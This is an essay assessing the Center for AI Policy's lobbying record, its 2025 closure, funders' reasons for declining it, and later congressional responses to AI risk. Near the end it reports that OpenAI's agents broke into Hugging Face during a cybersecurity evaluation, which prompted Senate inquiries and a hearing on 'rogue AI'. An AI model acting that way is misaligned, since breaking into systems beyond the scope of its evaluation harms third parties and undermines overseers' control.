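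- The Future of AI Innovation Act returned by February 2026, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026). CAIP had welcomed the original in its *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024) but objected that it relied entirely on voluntary standards.

In April 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte put several of these ideas into one bill, the American Leadership in AI Act. According to MacKenzie's *Representatives Lieu, Obernolte Introduce AI Bill*, the bill would make a federal AI standards center and the computing resource for researchers permanent in law, and protect AI whistleblowers.

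These revivals are good for the policies CAIP supported, but they are weak evidence of its influence. Most came after CAIP had closed, so the sponsors and committees evidently had their own reasons to continue, which suggests that the bills did not depend on CAIP.

### The Kean letter and the budget proposals

Green-Lowe's long list of CAIP's accomplishments includes 13 administrative filings (a category that covers comments to government agencies) and two efforts to influence Congress outside the usual process for a bill. It includes no testimony at a congressional hearing.

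CAIP surveyed congressional candidates and endorsed two who had pledged to promote AI safety, including Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies and asked pointed questions about whether they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. According to Green-Lowe, the letter "echoed some of the language" in CAIP's survey.

Shared wording would be better evidence of CAIP's influence than anything in the bills compared above, and the survey came before the letter. But Green-Lowe did not quote the matching phrases, and "voluntary commitments" was already a standard term in AI policy. Kean had also pledged to work on AI safety before CAIP endorsed him, so he might have written a similar letter anyway. At most, CAIP influenced the questions Kean asked the companies, which had no legal duty to change anything in response.

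The second effort concerned the annual defense authorization and spending bills for fiscal year 2026. Green-Lowe wrote that several offices had "specifically and proactively" invited CAIP to propose AI safety measures for these bills, and that it had submitted fifteen proposals. Such invitations are good evidence of access, because an office that only wanted to be polite could have met with CAIP without asking for proposals.

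Green-Lowe wrote his appeal while CAIP was still pressing offices to include the proposals, so it does not show whether any reached the final laws. CAIP's work largely stopped four months before the fiscal year began, so it could not lobby through the later stages. Green-Lowe also did not publish the proposals in his appeal or name the offices, so the appeal alone is not enough to connect an AI safety provision in either law to CAIP.

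### Three accepted edits

Green-Lowe reported that in three cases an office accepted CAIP's edits to its draft bill. This is CAIP's most important claim and the only one in his account that would count as a change to the text of legislation, but it is also among the hardest to test.

He said the edits would, for example, give a safety office more power, keep safety officials financially independent, or place new powers in an agency able to use them well. He thought they would have improved safety significantly. None of the three bills passed, which he blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress.

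He would not name the offices, saying that would be "a serious breach of DC norms", and described their members only as relatively senior and influential on AI policy. His explanation is believable, because a member who introduces a bill wants to be seen as its author, and an office that found its private dealings with a lobbyist in a fundraising appeal might not share a draft again. CAIP's website also offered to review drafts and suggest changes quietly.

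But outsiders cannot check the claim while the names of the bills are secret. They would need to compare each bill's text before and after CAIP's comments, then ask the office involved whether anyone else had requested the same change. They also cannot tell whether sponsors later revived any of the three bills, in which case some of CAIP's wording might still be before Congress.

There are some reasons to believe Green-Lowe's claim. It is modest, and his examples fit CAIP's known interests. CAIP's 2024 model bill, for instance, barred senior officials of the proposed agency from owning AI stocks. He also made the claim publicly, where staff from the offices concerned could read it and complain. However, he was asking for money to keep CAIP open, and he alone judged how much the edits mattered. Some offices probably accepted some edits, but it is much less clear whether those edits were important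 or whether the offices would have made them without CAIP.

### Meetings and events

With an average of six employees, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, by Green-Lowe's count. It also hosted 20 events, including eight briefings for staff, and published 14 research papers, 122 blog posts and 70 issues of a newsletter with more than 2,000 followers.

CAIP's 406 meetings over two years average about 50 a quarter. That was enough to meet quarterly with fewer than a tenth of the 535 members' offices, even if CAIP never met with committee staff. Green-Lowe wrote, however, that CAIP met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, for 30 minutes. He may have meant a small circle of specialists, or only the pace in the final months, when the team was largest.

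CAIP also faced much larger competitors. Green-Lowe put Meta's 2024 lobbying spending at $24 million. CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year to cover all its costs, including lobbying.

Green-Lowe recognized that the number of meetings proves little, since offices will see even unwelcome groups once or twice to avoid offending them. He put more weight on who attended and who initiated contact. CAIP's lobbyists routinely had repeat meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, he wrote, and those staffers often contacted CAIP for advice. If so, CAIP had real access. He expected the same people to ask for its help after a warning shot, but CAIP closed before it could find out whether they would.

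The Center for AI Policy's best-documented event was an exhibition in a House office building on February 24, 2025. The Center's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* describes teams from 14 universities showing staffers AI tools that designed new viruses, faked audio and misrepresented drone deployments. Representative Bill Foster attended for half an hour. He had already co-led the letter on DNA screening and promised to work on such risks in the House AI task force, so the event may have done more for staffers who were new to the subject. Green-Lowe said that many he met had never heard that AI could pose catastrophic risks.

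### Press coverage

CAIP counted 46 appearances in mainstream outlets such as Politico, Time and Fox News. Green-Lowe said the tone of the coverage mattered more than the amount. By his account, journalists had once portrayed AI safety advocacy as a naive or corrupt project of self-interested billionaires, and CAIP's patient work with reporters helped turn suspicion into "earnest support". He said advocates now appeared as "the heroes who are looking out for the public interest".

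Green-Lowe's claim about warmer press coverage is probably his weakest. The early suspicion was real, as Politico had reported on the billionaires behind AI safety lobbying. But he gave no examples of the later, warmer coverage and did not sort the 46 items by date or tone. Even a clear improvement would be hard to credit to CAIP, because larger groups were courting the same reporters while AI was becoming a bigger story. Being quoted also doesn't imply approval, since a reporter may quote an advocate simply to balance an article.

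The older story seems to have persisted. A reader who worked in government relations commented under Green-Lowe's appeal that there had been "an effective effort" to tie AI safety groups to their funders. He or she cited Politico and wondered whether the coverage had worried CAIP's donors. Chilson's article in Reason had made the same connection. CAIP may well have won the trust of particular journalists, but that is a smaller achievement than changing the public narrative.

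### The two congressional reports

Two documents from 2024 are natural places to look for evidence of whether CAIP changed how Congress as a whole thought about AI. A bipartisan group of four senators published a roadmap for AI policy in May, and a House task force followed with a 273-page report.

Green-Lowe harshly criticized both reports. He wrote that a few members and many staff had worked hard for a full assessment of catastrophic risk, but that the final reports did not reflect their views. By his account, the words "existential" and "alignment" appear only in two footnotes that dismiss existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. He found no proposal that would meaningfully address the danger, beyond a general wish to keep terrorists and rogue states from building weapons with AI.

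CAIP immediately attacked the Senate document in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), complaining that a year of listening sessions had produced no draft legislation. It was more polite about the House report, headlining its statement with praise for a "Landmark Report" while adding that Congress would need to do more to develop appropriate laws. The politeness made sense because CAIP needed continued access to the task force's members, but it also makes CAIP's press releases a poor guide to what the group thought it had achieved.

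The reports limit what CAIP can claim for its meetings, but they do not show that the meetings had no effect. Both were consensus documents, and staffers who took the risk seriously could have lost the argument over the final wording. CAIP was also still short of its full size when the reports came out. Green-Lowe himself wrote in May 2025 that any binding requirement on American developers of advanced AI was "at the very edge of the Overton window", meaning the range of policies that politicians treat as respectable. That included CAIP's central proposal, after two years of the group's work.

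The House report has outlasted CAIP's objections to it. Lieu and Obernolte's April 2026 bill would write many of the report's recommendations into law, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*.

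## Why it closed and what observers concluded

CAIP closed because it ran out of money. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, and Green-Lowe reported in May 2025 that it had roughly $150,000 in reserve. In 2024, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours recruiting each new employee that year and about one hour raising that person's salary for a year. In 2025, CAIP's funding fell by more than half.

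Eight funders turned CAIP down: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the writer Scott Alexander and the donor JueYan Zhang. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of AI safety work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed CAIP more than once, but Green-Lowe did not expect any new grant from it to arrive before September.

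Few of those who have tried to explain the closure are neutral. Green-Lowe lost his organization and wanted funders to change how they work. Tristan Williams, a former research fellow at CAIP, published a more self-critical account in September 2025, but he too was asking donors to support advocacy. Michael Dickens, a private donor who wants governments to slow AI development, gave CAIP $10,000 after its appeal. Neel Nanda, who urged caution about donating, is a researcher at Google DeepMind, which CAIP's bill would have regulated. The funders had decisions to defend, and most of what they said is known only because Green-Lowe published their emails.

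### Competing explanations

Thomas Larsen, CAIP's co-founder and first executive director, left in spring 2024, less than a year after the launch. Green-Lowe at first gave professional reasons, saying that Larsen had found political change harder than expected, thought CAIP too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived, and preferred research and forecasting to CAIP's daily work. Green-Lowe later wrote that Larsen had lost interest "mostly for private reasons" and that funders had given his departure far too much weight. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Larsen does not appear to have published his own. By Green-Lowe's account, CAIP still had a good reputation among donors in 2024. Larsen's exit may have hurt that reputation slowly, but something else probably contributed to its decline.

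Several people told Williams that CAIP's worst mistake was hiring too quickly. It put people in jobs that did not suit them and ended up short of technical expertise, and a later restructuring only partly fixed these problems. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, which Williams thought contributed to two founding team members leaving early. He began writing believing that funders simply opposed advocacy, but by the end he gave more weight to CAIP's own failings. His account deserves some trust because he had good reason to argue the opposite.

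Two other theories have little evidence to support them. One is that hostile press coverage frightened donors. The other is that funders with ties to AI companies avoid groups that might slow the industry. A commenter suspected this but was not confident, and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had funded CAIP despite such ties.

Green-Lowe argued that grantmakers prefer research because most of them come from research. He counted about four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate on the main funders' AI safety teams. This helps explain why so little money went to advocacy, but not why other advocates got it ahead of CAIP. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to the advocacy group ARI, also a 501(c)(4), in August 2024, according to *stop donating to ai safety research*, a 2026 forum post urging donors to fund lobbying.

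### The funders' judgments

Open Philanthropy gave the fullest reasons in its rejection email. It praised CAIP's policy thinking and said that its record in lobbying, the work CAIP existed to do, was better than expected but not strong enough to make "a sufficiently compelling case". It had doubts about CAIP's "political aptitudes" and suggested that CAIP's strengths lay in work an ordinary nonprofit could do, such as developing policy ideas and educating officials. It also said that several other advocacy groups were now doing great work and that there were too few donors to fund them all. The praise may count for less than the criticism, since a rejection letter has to be polite.

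The other replies were less detailed. Longview said that CAIP was doing good work but that other options were more promising. One LTFF manager, who had worked at CAIP until February 2024, told Green-Lowe that political advocacy seemed unpromising in general and that CAIP was not getting the results he hoped for. He offered to write out his objections but never did. Another LTFF manager worried that CAIP did not clearly distinguish unreliable AI from AI that might wipe out humanity, and that it would become less candid to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had openly stated its fear of extinction.

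Nanda made the best case for deferring to the funders. He argued that when every major funder has declined to support an organization, there is often a reason outsiders can't see, because funders hold private information and have little incentive to publish criticism. He listed things he could not check, including whether CAIP was offending people in Washington or crowding out better advocates. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted such a criticism if anyone had made it to him.

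Nanda's argument is strongest if the funders reached their views independently, and some evidently did not. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged relying mainly on what people in Washington said. A third LTFF manager said he did not know enough about CAIP's work to have a strong view. Eight refusals are therefore weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be. Dickens's support is also weak evidence, because he ranked CAIP among his top candidates in 2024 after spending an hour or two on each organization, and he said he knew little about politics.

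When asked whether CAIP had made a difference, Williams answered that "we don't really know." CAIP most likely closed because advocacy money was scarce, funders preferred other groups, and CAIP's staffing troubles made it easy to pass over. These reasons do not show that CAIP failed in Congress, since few of the funders seem to have looked closely at its work there.

### Advocacy or research

In a seven-part series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe estimated that the field had three governance researchers for every advocate. He called this ratio backwards because good policy ideas do not spread or get enacted on their own. Williams estimated that direct advocacy made up about 2.5% of AI safety spending, or $20 million out of $800 million a year, though he thought the true share could be from 1% to 15%.

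Larsen once sketched a way to compare policy work with safety research in "microdooms", where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an AI catastrophe. He gave a hypothetical project to regulate large training runs a 4% chance of getting its law passed, and guessed that the law would cut the risk by one percentage point. That makes the project's expected reduction 0.04 percentage points, or 400 microdooms. A year's work by an average new safety researcher came to about 1.6 microdooms. If the project took twelve staff-years, roughly what CAIP used over its life, it would reduce the risk by about 20 times as much per staff-year as the researcher's work.

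Larsen called both estimates terrible and offered them only as better than nothing. They also depend heavily on the law being good. If companies captured the new regulator, he noted, the law could raise the risk by five points instead of lowering it by one. On those figures, the project would do more harm than good on average if the chance of capture exceeded one in six. The main objection to funding advocacy is that it can do harm rather than just waste money, as a useless research paper would. A bad federal law can last for decades, and clumsy lobbying can turn AI safety into a partisan issue. Williams accepted these risks but argued that AI was entering politics whether or not safety advocates took part.

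Larsen's own career complicates the choice between funding research and funding advocacy. *Thomas Larsen*, a profile by the research training program MATS, lists him as a researcher at the AI Futures Project and a co-author of its scenario forecast AI 2027, a piece of research written for a wide audience. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* counts that forecast among the field's most influential work, alongside the advocacy campaign that stopped a moratorium on state AI laws. A donor could reasonably have backed either kind of work.

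More money has reached advocacy since CAIP closed. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan 501(c)(4), which is about what Williams thought the whole field spent on direct advocacy in a year. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that the group passed at least $5.5 million from donors to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. That is more than three times CAIP's minimum annual budget. The article criticizes the arrangement for hiding the donors' names. Money from an AI company also renews the worry about funders' interests, even if Anthropic favors regulation.

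AI safety lobbying has declined. *stop donating to ai safety research* compares the $310,000 that the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) spent on lobbying in 2025 with more than $100 million from the AI industry. Comparing a whole industry with a single group exaggerates the gap, though the gap would be very large on any count. Jobs are scarce too. A commenter in Britain with five or six years of lobbying experience had found only one or two suitable openings in AI safety over most of a year.

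### Drafting bills before a crisis

CAIP wanted finished legislation and friendly staffers in place before a warning shot. In July 2026, 14 months after CAIP closed, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

In September, Senator Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, called its leadership's decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk, according to Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Senators from both parties demanded information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). By Green-Lowe's account, the two congressional reports of 2024 had dismissed existential risk.

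Hawley then chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" on September 30, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. Hawley asked why developers should not simply pay for the damage their systems cause (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that existing laws might already offer some remedies. CAIP's bill had included a detailed liability section, but Hawley's own 2023 framework had already called for legal accountability.

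By then, Congress could turn to other advocates. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was working on chip exports and misuse of AI, and ControlAI, which campaigns to prevent human extinction, had briefed more than 250 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. ARI was still publishing policy papers. Congress also had its own June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act.

CAIP was right that an incident could change what senators would discuss, and that it helps to have a bill ready. But nobody was left on its payroll to advise the staffers it had built relationships with. Green-Lowe had promised to return if funding became available, and Williams had packaged CAIP's internal documents for a successor, but neither would be much help to a staffer who needed an answer the same day.

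By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law in response to the break-in. It moved faster after the September 11 attacks, passing the PATRIOT Act within seven weeks. The Dodd-Frank Act took almost two years from the worst of the 2008 crisis, and at that pace a response to the break-in could still come in 2028.

Critics of drafting early usually object that the text goes stale or locks in mistakes. CAIP's 2025 bill let its administrator update the technical thresholds as the technology changed, and Williams suggested that worried critics could ask for an expiry date. Both measures would reduce the danger of a bad law but not remove it. Members of Congress also like to write their own bills, a simpler problem that neither measure addresses.

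### Strong rules or modest ones

CAIP had asked for less than a ban on superintelligence because staffers would not listen to the idea. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban it. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes calls at the time from both industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI.

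Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who tried to evade the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place.

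CAIP wanted the government to be able to enforce a pause before one began, whereas Sanders and Casar would stop development first and build the agency during the pause. Green-Lowe argued that the government could not enforce a pause until it knew who owned the advanced chips and had hired people to analyze the data, which would take at least several months. His bill would have built that capacity and left a later government to decide whether to use it. The Sanders and Casar plan avoids the risk that the agency is created too late, but someone would have to enforce the pause before the agency existed.

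CAIP may have judged its audience correctly, even though the ban bill was later introduced. Green-Lowe was describing conversations from before June 2025, and the Hugging Face break-in happened between those conversations and the bill. A single member can introduce a bill in each chamber, and both sponsors are leading progressives, so many other offices may still react as CAIP described. Congress has not passed the ban. But the bill does show that CAIP's limit was temporary, so a group that had always asked for a ban would have looked well prepared by 2026, even if it had seemed unrealistic in 2024.

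Dickens thought safety groups should say what they believe even if it makes them look strange, because people who save their influence for later often never use it. CAIP's experience gives only limited support to the argument that modest proposals offend fewer people and are more likely to become law. Its own bill had no sponsor, but the modest bills it endorsed also failed to pass in the same Congress. Green-Lowe thought very few other groups were willing to ask for mandatory rules, and Williams said after the closure that he knew of no advocacy group still developing a full regulatory framework.

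### Experienced staff and constituents

CAIP later tried to make up for its founders' political inexperience. By 2025 its government relations team had three people who each had at least a decade of Washington experience, including a former legislative director for a Florida Republican and a former technology adviser to a Silicon Valley Democrat. Green-Lowe had tried offering lower salaries in 2024 and found that the candidates had "serious and obvious problems". Open Philanthropy still doubted CAIP's political skills after these hires, and Williams's contacts mentioned a gap in technical expertise. A small group will struggle to afford both experienced lobbyists and technical experts.

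Congressional offices also asked CAIP whom it represented, and it lost credibility when it had no good answer. It began recruiting students, expanded its network from 14 colleges to 25, and planned to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington in fall 2025, but it closed before then. Green-Lowe thought an effective national movement would need many thousands of volunteers and take years to build, but CAIP had only a month's money in the bank. Others have since taken up the work, including Humans First, a conservative populist group that has held town halls in ten cities across six states.

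### Agreeing on how to judge an advocacy group

Green-Lowe's angriest complaint was that nobody told him what CAIP had to achieve. He asked how many bills Open Philanthropy expected CAIP to edit for $2 million, and never found out. He had spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants knew in advance how many points they would earn for results such as enrolling clients in health insurance. He wanted AI safety funders to publish similar scoring systems, which they could overrule if they explained why.

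One grantmaker objected that advocates would try to raise their scores, for instance by booking hundreds of meetings with junior staffers who have no say over AI policy. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of the meetings. An LTFF manager doubted that any well-run fund used formal criteria, and Green-Lowe gave examples of foundations that do.

Deciding what to count is harder. Green-Lowe suggested counting meetings, events, favorable press mentions, endorsements printed by congressional offices, and bill edits weighted by importance. CAIP would have scored well on several of these, but most of them measure activity or access. Only the edits are outcomes, and those are customarily kept secret in Washington. A funder could ask the offices about them in confidence, but none of the rejections that Green-Lowe published mentions doing so.
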